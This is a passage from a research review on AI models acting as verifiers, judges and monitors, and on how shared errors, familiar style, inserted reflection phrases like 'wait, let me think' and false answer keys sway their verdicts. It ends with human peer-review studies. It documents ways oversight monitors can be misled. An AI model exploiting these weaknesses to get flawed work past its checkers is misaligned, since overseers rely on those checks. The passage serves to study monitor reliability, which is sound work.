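Other differences between the arrangements could have exaggerated the contrast. A solver with 95% accuracy can't gain more than 5 points from any verifier, so a strong model has little to gain by checking itself. Its few errors are also likely to be on the hardest problems, whereas solvers from other families include weak models with more obvious errors. The way the study grouped models, however, would make the family effect look smaller. Lu and colleagues treated DeepSeek as a separate family, but the DeepSeek models they used were Qwen models retrained on DeepSeek's reasoning, so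 some of the cross-family pairs were closely related.

Lu and colleagues measured resemblance directly by using an embedding model to compare the solutions of 12 smaller models. The more alike two models' solutions were on average, the more often one accepted the other's wrong solutions. This held within and across families, and in the cross-family pairs the gain fell as similarity rose. The results for false acceptance were similar when they instead used the probability the verifier assigned to the solver's text. They subtracted each solver's average from this measure so that a solver whose writing was predictable to every model didn't count as similar to all of them.

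Lu and colleagues conclude that verifiers are biased towards solutions resembling their own, but shared errors would also produce this result. Two solutions that average the cyclist's speeds and arrive at 25 km/h will have similar embeddings because they have the same content, even if their styles differ. The similarity score also averages over right and wrong solutions, so two accurate models may look similar mainly because they both tend to be right.

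### What reasoning training changes

Lu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models before and after the training that improves their reasoning. Both families became better at solving problems, and Qwen3 improved much more. They also became more likely to accept their own wrong solutions and gained less from checking their own work, but they became better at verifying the work of other model families.

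Lu and colleagues suggest that these models already check their work while solving. They searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", and found them in 96% of Qwen3's and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A model that misses an error on one check may well miss it on the next. This can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5 also became more likely to accept its own errors after training, even though it almost never checked its work in this way.

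Gains were also generally larger for maths, logic puzzles and Sudoku than for questions of fact. A verifier can check a completed Sudoku without being able to solve it, but to check a fact it usually has to know the fact. Shared ignorance should therefore do less harm when checking and solving are different tasks. In the cyclist problem, a judge could test Solution C by working out the travel time. At 25 km/h, 120 km takes 4.8 hours, but the two legs take 3 and 2 hours, or 5 in total. Even a judge that would have averaged the speeds itself might notice the mismatch. Yet models checking their own work gained little on any type of problem, so they may not have used such checks where they could.

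### Models that accept their own wrong answers

The most detailed evidence on whether models accept their own errors comes from medical images. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, tested six small open-weight models that can read images, using questions about scans and tissue samples from five datasets. When the models checked their own answers in a fresh context, they accepted 71% of the wrong ones. Medical images are an unfavourable case, since false acceptance in a smaller comparison was 22–34 percentage points higher on them than on everyday images.

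A verifier that accepts 71% of its own errors may accept other models' errors just as often. Jin and colleagues therefore had every model judge every other model's wrong answers as well as its own, without saying which model had written them. This produced 122,364 verdicts on 20,394 wrong answers. Their statistical analysis accounted for differences in how lenient the verifiers were overall, how convincing each model's errors were, and how lenient each verifier was on particular questions, whichever model had answered them.

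All six verifiers were still more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors, with odds of acceptance 2.32 to 8.53 times as high. If a verifier accepted 60% of other models' wrong answers, it would accept about 78% of its own at the low end of that range and about 93% at the high end.

Jin and colleagues say these results don't identify the cause, which could be shared blind spots, the style of the answers or something else. But the answers had little room to differ in style, because the models were told to answer concisely and some questions needed only a "yes" or "no". All wrong answers to a yes-or-no question have the same content, so an own-error effect on those questions alone would suggest that wording was the cause.

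To see whether the models simply preferred their own answers, right or wrong, Jin and colleagues ran a second test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The last two columns show how much more often each verifier accepted its own answers than other models' answers, in percentage points:

| Verifier | Odds ratio for own errors (main test) | Own wrong answers | Own right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
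| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 8.53 | +13.0 | +14.0 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 5.38 | +36.0 | +10.0 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision 7B | 4.36 | +18.1 | +8.1 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 3.17 | +14.0 | +13.1 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 2.37 | +5.8 | +12.9 |
| Lingshu 7B | 2.32 | +18.7 | +4.8 |

On average, the preference was 7 points stronger for wrong answers. Jin and colleagues conclude that a general preference for a model's own output can't fully explain the own-error effect. But the difference comes largely from Gemma 4, and three of the six verifiers showed almost no difference or a difference in the opposite direction.

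The test is also weaker than it seems at separating shared errors from a preference for one's own text. A verifier that answers the question again and compares results will accept its own answer, right or wrong, and will sometimes reject another model's right answer because it can't answer that question itself. It would therefore appear to prefer its own right answers even if it had no preference for how they were written.

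Stronger evidence for shared errors comes from giving the models the same image and question again without their first answer, so that they had no earlier text to recognise or prefer. When the first answer was wrong, the new one repeated the error or was compatible with it 79% of the time. In a stricter recount of 1,503 wrong answers, 75.7% of the new answers repeated the error, 8.3% were right, and 16.0% had a different or unclear error.

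Some of this repetition may come from how the models generated their answers. In a related test, Jin and colleagues set the models to choose the most likely token every time, which tends to make a model repeat itself. But asking an overseer again doesn't provide an independent opinion if it generates its answers this way. Jin and colleagues got better results from checks that tied the verdict to a specific detail in the image.

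Leniency also contributed to the high acceptance rate. For 255 answers that Phi-4 had accepted, Jin and colleagues gave it a different answer to the same question. It accepted both answers in 73% of cases. In 68 of the 255 pairs, the two answers were "yes" and "no", and Phi-4 accepted both in 63 of them. A verifier that accepts opposite answers isn't checking them against a firm answer of its own, so shared errors can't explain all of these acceptances.

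### Errors that survive repeated correction

Developers sometimes have a model revise its work in response to a verifier's comments. Jin and colleagues simulated this over five rounds, using the same model as solver and verifier. In each round, a fresh copy of the model judged the current answer, and the solver received the verdict and explanation before answering again.

Depending on the dataset, only 1.5–5.9% of initially wrong answers ended up right, while 67–96% were still wrong at the end and had the verifier's approval. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. The instructions may have contributed to the fall by asking the solver for "a corrected answer" even when the verifier had approved its answer.

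This experiment shows how a false acceptance can leave an error uncorrected. It doesn't show how much this depends on the verifier being the same model, because Jin and colleagues didn't report a version with a different model as verifier. Given how lenient all six models were towards one another's errors, a different verifier might have helped only modestly.

### Shared errors or a similar style

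Awuni and colleagues found that judges favored answers from their own model family in a setting where shared errors are a less natural explanation. Most of the prompts were open-ended requests with no single right answer, and no judge evaluated its own output. On average, a family's answers got 6.7 percentage points more support from the judge in that family than from the others, ranging from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. The average depended heavily on the Qwen judge and fell to 3.7 points without it.

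The effect was closely related to how familiar the wording was to the judge. After controlling for quality, length and other differences, Awuni and colleagues found that a judge's odds of supporting an answer were about 1.35 times as high if the answer came from its own model family. When they also controlled for how probable the text was to the judge, the ratio fell to about 1.12, a 61% reduction in the family effect on the log-odds scale.

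Awuni and colleagues warn against reading the 61% as the share that familiarity causes, because something else could make a text both more familiar and more appealing to the judge. But they measured familiarity only over the first 400 characters of each answer, so agreement with the answer's conclusion is a less likely explanation than if they had used the whole text.

The similarity of the texts' embeddings, however, had no detectable relation to the judges' support. Lu and colleagues used the same embedding model and found that similarity was associated with false acceptance. The results may differ because the embeddings in their study mostly picked up shared errors. Two solutions to a maths problem can contain the same mistake and so have similar content, but answers to an open-ended request rarely share an error. The two studies also used different models and gave the judges different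 tasks, so this explanation is tentative.

Judges can therefore favour related models in at least two ways, by sharing their errors and by preferring their style. Kim and colleagues' judges overrated models from their own company without reading any text, and Awuni and colleagues' judges favoured their own family where there was usually no right answer. Both effects could occur at once when a judge reads a chain of thought that ends in a checkable answer, but none of these studies varied error and style independently.

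Roytburg and colleagues came closer by comparing solutions that reached the same wrong final answer. Three larger judges still preferred their own solutions, but this might be because they treated the same steps as correct, rather than because they favored the wording. For example, one solution to the cyclist problem could reach 25 km/h by averaging the speeds and another through an arithmetic slip. A judge that treats averaging as the correct method would accept only the first solution's reasoning, even if both were written in the same style.

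## What makes a model judge trust a chain of thought or a proof

A judge that reads a full chain of thought has more chances to catch a mistake than one that sees only the answer, but the chain may also persuade it to accept a wrong answer. In the cyclist problem, a judge that sees only "25 km/h" has to solve the problem or guess. A judge that reads Solution C can notice that it averages the speeds, or it can accept the plausible reason and the check at the end.

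### Verdicts with and without the reasoning

Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) tested which happens more often in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*. They had ten judges mark answers "correct" or "incorrect", once from the answer alone and once with the chain of thought behind it. The questions came from two general-knowledge datasets and two maths datasets, 500 from each. The judges had to give their verdicts without reasoning first.

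The table shows six of the judges on one of the general-knowledge datasets, Natural Questions. Qwen3 8B wrote the answers, and only 23% of them were right. Tu and colleagues report errors as shares of all answers, which the table converts to shares of the wrong and right ones:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, answer only | Wrong answers accepted, with chain | Right answers accepted, answer only | Right answers accepted, with chain |
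|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 50% | 86% | 84% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58% | 74% | 94% | 94% |
| GLM-4-Z1 32B | 19% | 57% | 75% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 89% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 91% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 91% | 56% |

The first three judges, which Tu and colleagues class as weak, accepted many more wrong answers after reading the reasoning. The three strong judges accepted fewer, and the researchers conclude that strong judges can sometimes use reasoning as evidence. But the strong judges mostly became more likely to reject answers, rather than better at telling right from wrong. GPT-4o barely changed, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also rejected many more right answers. Claude's overall accuracy rose only because most answers in this dataset were wrong. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, its accuracy would have fallen from about 81% to 74%,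 while DeepSeek's would have risen slightly, from 73% to 76%.

When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the chains of thought, every judge became more likely to accept wrong answers after reading them. Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's reasoning looks plausible and well organised even when wrong.

On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, seeing the chain of thought made Qwen3 8B more credulous, but its accuracy rose because most of the answers were right. Its verdicts matched the answer key 75% of the time without the chain and 95% with it. A judge that accepted everything would have scored 94%, since 470 of the 500 answers were right. Of the 30 wrong answers, Qwen accepted 12 without the chain and 26 with it.

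Resemblance doesn't seem to explain these changes. On Natural Questions, Qwen3 8B's acceptance of wrong answers rose by 36 percentage points when it read its own reasoning. GLM-4-Z1, from a different developer, showed a 38-point rise when it read the same text. Tu and colleagues also had three Qwen3 models judge their answers immediately after writing them. Qwen3 8B accepted 61% of its answers in this test and 62% as an outside judge that could see the chain. For Qwen3 32B, the largest model, the figures were 80% and 84%. Khullar and colleagues found much more leniency when models reviewed what they had just done, but their models were rating code and risky actions, not answers to factual questions.

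### Interrupting a chain

Tu and colleagues next edited the chains but not the answers. They inserted four true but irrelevant statements, such as "The Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days". In other versions, they made some or all of these statements false, for example by changing 365 days to 100. About 45% of the answers in this test were right.

With the original chain, Qwen3 8B accepted 91% of the answers. When the chain opened with the four true statements, it accepted 61%, about the same as with no chain. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 49% to 18%, and DeepSeek-V3.1's fell from 24% to 1%, so it rejected nearly every right answer. Llama 3.1 8B's rate barely changed, at 93%. The same statements usually lowered acceptance less when they came at the end of a chain, where Qwen accepted 86% and GPT-4o 39%.

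When all four opening statements were false, Qwen's acceptance rate fell further, to 48%, but GPT-4o's rose slightly, to 23%. For these judges, the interruption mattered more than the truth of the inserted statements.

Tu and colleagues call the first edit a test of fluency, but the inserted sentences are fluent, and the edit removes coherence instead. It also makes the text less predictable to any model, so a loss of trust could reflect either a preference for coherent reasoning or the preference for familiar text that other researchers have measured. Losing trust in such a chain can also be reasonable. The judges' task was to mark the answer, and DeepSeek failed badly by that standard. But an overseer who reads a chain to find out whether a model is working properly would have good reason to worry if the chain opened with facts about the Earth's orbit.

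### Phrases that imitate reflection

Models trained to reason at length often write phrases such as "wait" or "let me check". Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether such a phrase alone could change a verdict. Model judges chose between two answers to open-ended requests, one of which people had already marked as better. Inserting "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the answers made the DeepSeek models tested more likely to choose the second.

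Wang and colleagues tried the phrase because the DeepSeek judges already tended to favour the second answer. On one dataset, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, agreed with the human preference 85% of the time when the better answer came second and 60% when it came first. They suggest that such models treat the first answer as a draft and the second as a conclusion, because their training examples begin with reasoning and end with an answer. They call the effect "superficial reflection bias".

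This could be a preference for the judge's own style, since R1 writes this way itself. Some of the evidence fits this explanation. On the same dataset, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first answer, with 90% agreement when the better answer came first and 65% when it came second. A version of Llama retrained on R1's reasoning favoured the second answer, with 72% agreement when the better answer came second and 61% when it came first. The retrained model may have learned R1's judging habits along with its writing style.

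But DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model, preferred the second answer most strongly. It agreed with people 93% of the time when the better answer came second and only 39% when it came first. The inserted phrase also affected it. Wang and colleagues think V3 and R1 share training data, so V3 may still have learned to associate such phrases with good answers.

A judge might instead respond to any sign of effort, or take "wait" to mean that what follows corrects what came before. The last explanation is quite plausible because the phrase comes between the answers and is part of neither. Separating these explanations would require testing judges that don't write this way, and also testing other signs of effort, such as "I checked this twice". Llama 3 would be a good judge to test, since Lu and colleagues rarely found phrases like "wait" in its solutions. The experiment shows that some judges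 reward the appearance of reflection, but not that they reward it because it looks like their own.

### Judges that reason before deciding

The weak judges in the study by Tu and colleagues might have been less credulous if they had been able to reason first. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested three small Qwen3 models as judges, each with and without reasoning before answering, so that only the reasoning differed. The judges chose the better of two answers from RewardBench, a standard test for judges.

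Reasoning raised the accuracy of Qwen3 4B from 77% to 96% on maths and code, and from 60% to 79% on pairs of chat answers chosen to be hard to tell apart. On safety questions, reasoning raised accuracy only from 84% to 88%, while a detailed list of criteria raised it to 95%. Even with reasoning, the smallest model, Qwen3 0.6B, stayed below 50% on the hard chat and safety questions, which is worse than random guessing.

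Reasoning also made the 4B model's verdicts harder to sway. Jayarao and colleagues had another model pad the worse answer with extra words. The 4B model kept its verdict 74% of the time without reasoning and 83% with it. When they added a sentence attributing an answer to "Qwen3", "ChatGPT" or a "Human Expert", it kept its verdict 91% of the time without reasoning and 93% with it. The gain came mostly from maths and code, where the rate rose from 87% to 97%. On chat answers, the label changed slightly more verdicts when the model reasoned. Reasoning may weaken the effect of a label mainly when the judge can check the work.

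Wang and colleagues compared separate reasoning and non-reasoning models and found less consistent results. They attached a fake expert endorsement to a wrong answer in a list of ten. On maths questions, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell only from 94% to 91%, while DeepSeek-V3's fell from 60% to 33%. But on history questions, the accuracy of the Llama model retrained on R1's reasoning fell from 61% to 29%, while ordinary Llama's fell only from 69% to 52%. R1 itself was easy to sway on preference questions, where a false claim that most people favoured the worse answer cut its accuracy on one dataset from 73% to 37%.

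These studies mostly test whether a judge can ignore padding, endorsements and labels, not whether it can recognize its own mistakes. In Lu and colleagues' study, models became more likely to accept their own mistakes after reasoning training. Working through a problem again helps a judge ignore an irrelevant endorsement, but it won't expose an error the judge repeats.

### Following a chain and judging it sound

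Another way to test a chain of thought's influence is to give it to a different model and see what that model answers. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) put one model's chain of thought where a second model's own reasoning would normally go. They first had another model remove any explicit statement of the answer, so that the second model couldn't copy it.

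One study tested five models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on 100 problems that involved calculating a medical value from a patient's notes. Two models gave the same answer 25% of the time with no reasoning, and up to 66% of the time when they shared a chain of thought. On a second set of tasks, where models had to state the rule behind some examples, agreement rose from 54% to 62%.

Much of the agreement was on wrong answers. None of the chains raised the five models' average accuracy on the medical problems above 40%, so on average a pair of models could both be right on at most 40% of them. At least 26 of the 66 percentage points of agreement were therefore on wrong answers. Chains from weak models also made stronger models less accurate. GPT-OSS 20B got 45% of the problems right with no reasoning and 43% with its own, but only 24% with a chain from a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

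The second model was continuing a text that looked like its own unfinished work, not judging whether the chain was right, so this doesn't show that models trust each other's reasoning. Suppose it receives the first half of Solution C, which gives the two speeds equal weight because both legs are equally long. The natural next step is to average the speeds and answer 25. The same model might reject Solution C if asked to mark it. It might also approve a proof that it could never have completed.

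The experiment is still relevant to oversight, because a judge that reads a chain before solving the problem might follow the chain instead of checking it. Training can also make a chain more influential without making it more accurate. Pal and colleagues trained a small DeepSeek model on the medical problems with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. Models that received its chains agreed with each other 11% of the time before the training and 39% afterwards, but their average accuracy stayed at about 30%. In a small survey, 15 researchers in computing and healthcare also tended to prefer the chains that produced more agreement, though they rated only four kinds of chain, mostly for clarity and not for correctness.

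### When the monitor knows the answer

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether giving a judge the correct answer keeps it from being swayed by a chain of thought. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote step-by-step solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult multidisciplinary test. The researchers used physicists' annotations and a debate between two models to find the first false step, if any, in each solution, and the lead author settled disagreements. Of the 237 solutions, 130 were sound, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer despite an error in the reasoning.

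Eight models acted as monitors and flagged any solution they thought contained an error. Yeadon and colleagues scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed solutions flagged and the share of sound ones passed. Guessing would score 50%. The monitors averaged 64% without the correct answer and 80% with it.

Most of this improvement could have come from comparing answers. A program that ignored the reasoning and flagged every solution with a wrong answer would have scored 89%. When monitors knew the correct answer, the share of wrong-answer solutions they flagged rose by 30 percentage points. The share they flagged of the 24 solutions with a right answer but faulty reasoning fell by 8 points, though the uncertainty runs from a fall of 20 to a rise of 3. Even when they knew the answer, monitors named the exact faulty step in only 38% of the flawed solutions, up from 26%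 when they didn't.

The result for those 24 solutions is weak evidence about serious errors, because only two contained a substantive failure in the argument for the answer. The rest had false side claims, numerical slips that didn't affect the answer, or mistakes that the model made while exploring or later repaired.

A second experiment gives stronger evidence, because only the supplied answer changed while the solutions stayed the same. Yeadon and colleagues took 82 solutions with wrong answers and told seven of the monitors that each wrong answer was known to be correct. The monitors flagged these solutions 66 percentage points less often than when they had the true answer, and 39 points less often than when they had no answer. In 177 cases, a monitor with no answer had found the exact faulty step. The monitors passed the solution in 98 of these cases when told the wrong answer was correct,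 compared with only 2 when given the true answer.

The opposite change made monitors report errors that weren't there. When the researchers supplied a wrong answer alongside 50 sound solutions, the monitors flagged them 58 percentage points more often. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, they placed the error in a middle step of the reasoning, not the conclusion.

Stronger monitors were no harder to mislead. Fable 5, the most accurate monitor when given no answer, flagged 83% of the solutions with wrong answers in that condition, but only 19% when told that those answers were right. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 84% to 27%.

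This experiment suggests how shared errors could affect a judge's view of the reasoning itself. A judge that would average the cyclist's speeds may treat 25 as correct before it examines Solution C's steps, much as if it had been told that it was. It may then find the steps convincing because they lead to 25. The effect may be weaker for answers that monitors work out themselves, which Yeadon and colleagues didn't test. Their prompt described the supplied answer as known to be correct, so it was reasonable for monitors to give it a lot of weight.

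### Models that grade their own proofs

A proof usually leaves less room for this shortcut because the problem already states what to prove, so a judge has to examine the argument. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had 13 experts with experience in top mathematics competitions mark 5,062 proofs by six models as correct or incorrect. When two experts marked the same proof, they agreed 90% of the time. The best model judge, GPT-5, matched the experts' verdicts on 89% of 292 test proofs.

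Giving model judges a reference solution made little difference in this setting. Dekoninck and colleagues tested eight judges with one, and each judge's accuracy changed by between −2.7 and +4.7 percentage points. The physics monitors gained far more from knowing the answer, probably because they could compare it with the conclusion of the solution they were checking.

Dekoninck and colleagues also compared how well four models judged their own proofs and one another's. The last column of the table averages the other three models' accuracy on the same proofs, to show whether those proofs were simply harder to judge:

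| Judge | Accuracy on its own proofs | Average accuracy on the other three models' proofs | The other three judges' average accuracy on this model's proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.4% | 86.4% | 84.3% |
| o4-mini | 81.3% | 84.7% | 84.6% |
| o3 | 76.9% | 86.2% | 84.6% |
| Qwen3 235B | 84.4% | 80.3% | 84.2% |

Three of the four models judged their own proofs less accurately than other models' proofs. Other judges had no special difficulty with those same proofs, so the problem seems to arise when a model judges its own work. Dekoninck and colleagues conclude that models struggle to recognise their own mistakes. This is likely, but a model also loses accuracy when it rejects its own correct proofs, and the comparison doesn't distinguish between accepting flawed proofs and rejecting correct ones.

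The differences are also less certain than they look, because the individual accuracies have margins of error of about 3 to 5 points and some of the ranges overlap. Margins this size imply about 250 verdicts for each combination of judge and writer, but the whole test set has only 292 proofs. The calculation probably treated repeated verdicts on the same 50 or so proofs as independent, which would make the margins too narrow.

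A model can still usefully judge its own proofs. Dekoninck and colleagues had o4-mini write eight proofs for each problem and pick the best. A proof picked at random was right 26% of the time. o4-mini's choice was right about 36% of the time when it graded each proof separately, and 47% when it compared the proofs in pairs. All the candidates were its own, so a general bias toward its own work couldn't help it choose between them.

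### A negligible family effect in another set of proofs

*QEDBench* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the results on self-grading. Five models wrote proofs for 272 university-level problems, and 48 experts scored the proofs from 0 to 1. Seven model judges then scored the same proofs. The researchers estimated how much a judge's score rose when a model from its own family had written the proof, after adjusting for the expert score, the judge's overall strictness and each proof's difficulty.

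The effect was −0.014 for DeepSeek, −0.009 for GPT, −0.002 for Claude and +0.033 for Gemini. Gonzalez and colleagues call these effects negligible, and they are small compared with the differences between judges. Llama 4 Maverick passed 75% of the proofs that the experts failed, and even GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38%.

Dekoninck and colleagues count wrong verdicts, while Gonzalez and colleagues estimate a shift in the average score. Suppose a judge marks 100 proofs by another model and 100 of its own, and half of each set are sound. It wrongly accepts 8 of the other model's proofs and wrongly rejects 8, but wrongly accepts 12 of its own and wrongly rejects 12. Its accuracy is 84% on the other model's proofs and 76% on its own. It accepts 50 proofs from each set, however, so the average score is the same and a regression would show no bias.

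Extra leniency can also be hard to see in an average when most of the proofs are good. The experts passed 86% of Gemini 3.0 Pro's proofs, so 14% had flaws that mattered. If Gemini gave all of its extra credit to those flawed proofs, an average rise of 0.033 would mean about 0.24 extra points for each one. There is no evidence that it did this, but the small average rise doesn't rule it out.

The two studies also differ in whose proofs the models judged. The four models in the Open Proof Corpus comparison judged their own proofs. In QEDBench, only Gemini 3.0 Pro did so, and it had the largest effect. The GPT, Claude and DeepSeek judges scored proofs by other models from their families, such as Claude Opus 4.5 judging Claude Sonnet 4.5. These comparisons could miss a blind spot specific to one model.

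Together, the studies suggest that model judges don't score proofs much higher for being in their own family's style, but may still be worse at finding their own mistakes. The evidence for the second point is thinner because it comes from four models and probably only about 50 proofs by each.

Appearance may still affect the scores. Gonzalez and colleagues measured how densely each proof used LaTeX, the typesetting code for mathematical symbols. Denser proofs got slightly higher scores from Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.16, but not from GPT-5.2 Pro. They interpret this as "proof by intimidation", in which dense notation makes a weak argument look rigorous. The correlations account for less than 3% of the variation in scores, and the analysis doesn't rule out that better proofs use more symbols. If the effect is real, these two judges favor proofs that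 look rigorous, regardless of who wrote them.

### Equally correct reasoning by different strategies

None of these seven studies varies the reasoning strategy while holding correctness fixed. Tu and colleagues changed the coherence of a chain, Wang and colleagues added a phrase between answers, and Yeadon and colleagues changed what the monitor believed about the conclusion. The proof studies compared writers, who differ in strategy, skill and wording. The seven studies therefore can't show whether a judge that prefers algebra would score Solution B above the equally correct Solution A.

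Gonzalez and colleagues come closest to the question. They told their experts to give full credit to any valid proof, even if it took an unusual route. DeepSeek-V3 rejected 12% of the proofs the experts passed, a higher share than any other judge, and the researchers suggest that it can't recognise valid work that departs from standard templates. But they didn't compare its verdicts on standard and unusual proofs, so it may just be strict with both.

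A test with wrong solutions would need the same error in both strategies, which is possible for some errors. If Solution A added 3 and 2 hours to get 6, and Solution B added 3/60 and 2/60 to get 6/60, both would give 20 km/h. A judge that accepted one and rejected the other would be responding to how the solution was built or written. The error of averaging the two speeds is harder to put in both solutions, because it is itself a choice of strategy. A judge that accepts it may favor the method, make the same mistake itself, or both.

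## Experts judging work from their own field or school

Journals, funders and exam boards choose judges who know the kind of work in question, so the judge and the author often have similar training. Economists have studied how this affects real exams and grants, in some cases with candidates or proposals assigned to judges at random. In these studies, Spanish examiners tended to select candidates who were strong in the examiners' own subjects, and US grant committees favoured applicants whose work committee members had cited, but medical researchers gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise.

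The studies also differ in what they count as similar. A mathematician marking Solution B to the cyclist problem might favour it because a friend wrote it, because travel problems are their speciality, because they also got 24 km/h, or because it uses algebra, as they usually do. These are preferences for a person, a topic, a conclusion and a method. A preference for a method is closest to a preference for one's own reasoning style, but it is also the hardest to find evidence about.

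### Examiners who are strictest on their own subject

In *Do recruiters prefer applicants with similar skills?*, Bagues and Perez-Villadoniga (2012) studied the entry exams for judges and prosecutors in Spain, which about 4,000 people took each year during the study period. After a multiple-choice test, candidates took two oral exams before a committee of nine judges, prosecutors and other legal experts. The first exam was mainly on civil and criminal law, and the second was on procedural, commercial, administrative and social law. A lottery assigned candidates to committees, so the committees' expertise was unrelated to the quality of their candidates.

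The 2009 working paper by Bagues and Perez-Villadoniga covers 27 committees and 9,299 candidates. Committees with more specialists in civil and criminal law gave lower marks in the first oral exam, by 0.25 marks out of 25 for each standard-deviation increase in expertise. Yet the candidates they hired had scored 0.42 points higher on the multiple-choice test, which mostly covered the same subjects.

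Examiners who mark their own subject more strictly can produce this result even if they don't favor people like themselves. Suppose Ana would normally get 18 marks in the first exam, on criminal law, and 13 in the second, on procedural law, while Bea would get 13 and 18. The pass mark is 12.5 in both. A committee of criminal lawyers takes 2 marks off everyone in the first exam, so Bea fails it with 11 and Ana passes both. A committee of procedural lawyers takes 2 marks off everyone in the second exam instead, so Ana fails it with 11 and Bea passes both. Each committee therefore hires the candidate who is stronger in its own subject.

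Bagues and Perez-Villadoniga argue that this can be a sensible way to examine people. In their model, an examiner sees a signal of each candidate's ability between 0 and 1 and sets a pass mark l. The examiner's accuracy, a, also runs from 0 to 1. The model implies that

- the share of strong candidates who pass is (1 − l)(1 + al)
- the share of weak candidates who pass is (1 − l)(1 − al).

With a pass mark of 0.5, a fully accurate examiner passes 75% of strong candidates and 25% of weak ones. An examiner with zero accuracy passes 50% of each, so raising the pass mark would only exclude more of both. Examiners therefore have reason to be stricter where they can judge well than where they can't.

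A preference for certain subjects could have the same effect. Someone who thinks criminal law matters most might become a criminal lawyer and then give it more weight as an examiner. Bagues and Perez-Villadoniga acknowledge that their data can't separate the two explanations. The similarity effect is small, at about 5% of a standard deviation in test scores. It lost statistical significance when they controlled for the committees' age, gender and experience, though the estimate hardly changed.

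### Reviewers who mark down research close to their own

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment within a real grant competition at a US medical school. They recruited 142 researchers, about a third of whom had published on the competition's topic, endocrine-related disease. Each researcher scored 15 randomly assigned proposals of the 150, from 1 to 10, without knowing who had written them.

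Boudreau and colleagues hired a librarian to label each proposal with standard medical keywords, then measured how close each reviewer was to it by comparing those keywords with the ones on the reviewer's own publications. The most distant reviewers gave scores 0.86 points higher than the closest ones, after adjusting for differences between proposals and for each reviewer's general strictness.

Boudreau and colleagues think that experts notice more problems in work close to their own field. Anyone with medical training can see why a new diabetes treatment would be valuable, but it may take a specialist to see why a particular proposal won't work. According to Joshua Krisch in *The Scientist*, a 2016 study by Stephen Gallo and colleagues similarly found that the harshest critiques often come from reviewers who know the field best.

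Rivalry could also explain why reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise, since a reviewer may not want a competitor to get the money. Boudreau and colleagues argue that rivalry should most affect the very closest proposals, whereas scores rose steadily with distance. They also found no sign that the effect of distance depended on the reviewer's seniority or the proposal's novelty. But the seniority and novelty tests used only 689 of the 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs and gave imprecise estimates, so rivalry may still have played a part.

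The experiment also does not show that the close reviewers were right, because Boudreau and colleagues had no independent measure of the proposals' quality. Ranking the proposals by the closest experts' scores would have moved each one by about 32 places on average, though using fewer scores would cause some movement in any case.

These reviewers were strict, whereas models often accept errors they would have made themselves. One reason for the difference may be that the reviewers knew more than the applicants, an advantage a model lacks when it checks its own answer. The reviewers had published about ten times as many papers, so they had probably already met many of the problems the applicants had overlooked.

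### Separating favouritism from better information

In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, the economist Danielle Li (2017) studied grant committees at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Unlike the reviewers in the medical school experiment, NIH committee members know who the applicants are and discuss the stronger applications before voting. Li counted an applicant as close to a reviewer if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

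Good scientists are cited more and also deserve more grants, so comparing close applicants with others would be misleading. Li instead compared applicants whose work had been cited by the same number of committee members, but by different numbers of permanent members. Permanent members serve for four years and have more influence than temporary ones, partly because each usually gives the first assessment of eight to ten applications, while a temporary member does so for one or two. But the two groups have similar publication records, and many people serve in both roles at different times.

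Li also needed to know how good the applications were, including the rejected ones. NIH applicants often apply with nearly complete research and often publish it even if they don't get the grant. For each application, Li looked for papers by the applicant that matched its title and appeared within a year of the review, then counted the papers' citations.

With a measure of quality, it is possible to tell favouritism from expertise. Leaving out Li's other adjustments, the equation is

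chance of funding = baseline + b × closeness + c × quality + e × closeness × quality.

Here b measures bias, because it raises the chance of funding for close applicants however good their applications are. The term e measures expertise, because it makes funding depend more on quality when the reviewers are close. The following made-up chances of funding show the difference:

| Reviewers | Weak application | Strong application |
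|---|---|---|
| Distant | 15% | 25% |
| Close and biased, but no better informed | 20% | 30% |
| Close and better informed, but unbiased | 10% | 30% |
| Close, biased and better informed | 15% | 35% |

In the last row, the weak application does as well as it would with distant reviewers. Bias still helps it, because unbiased experts would fund it only 10% of the time.

In *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, an earlier draft of the study, Li (2013) found both effects in real data on 93,558 applications from 1992 to 2005, about a quarter of which were funded. Each additional permanent committee member who had cited the applicant raised the chance of funding by 0.5 percentage points through bias, as much as an increase in quality of a quarter of a standard deviation would have. The bias was similar, at 0.7 points for each close reviewer, when Li instead compared applications by the same person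 to committees with different numbers of close reviewers.

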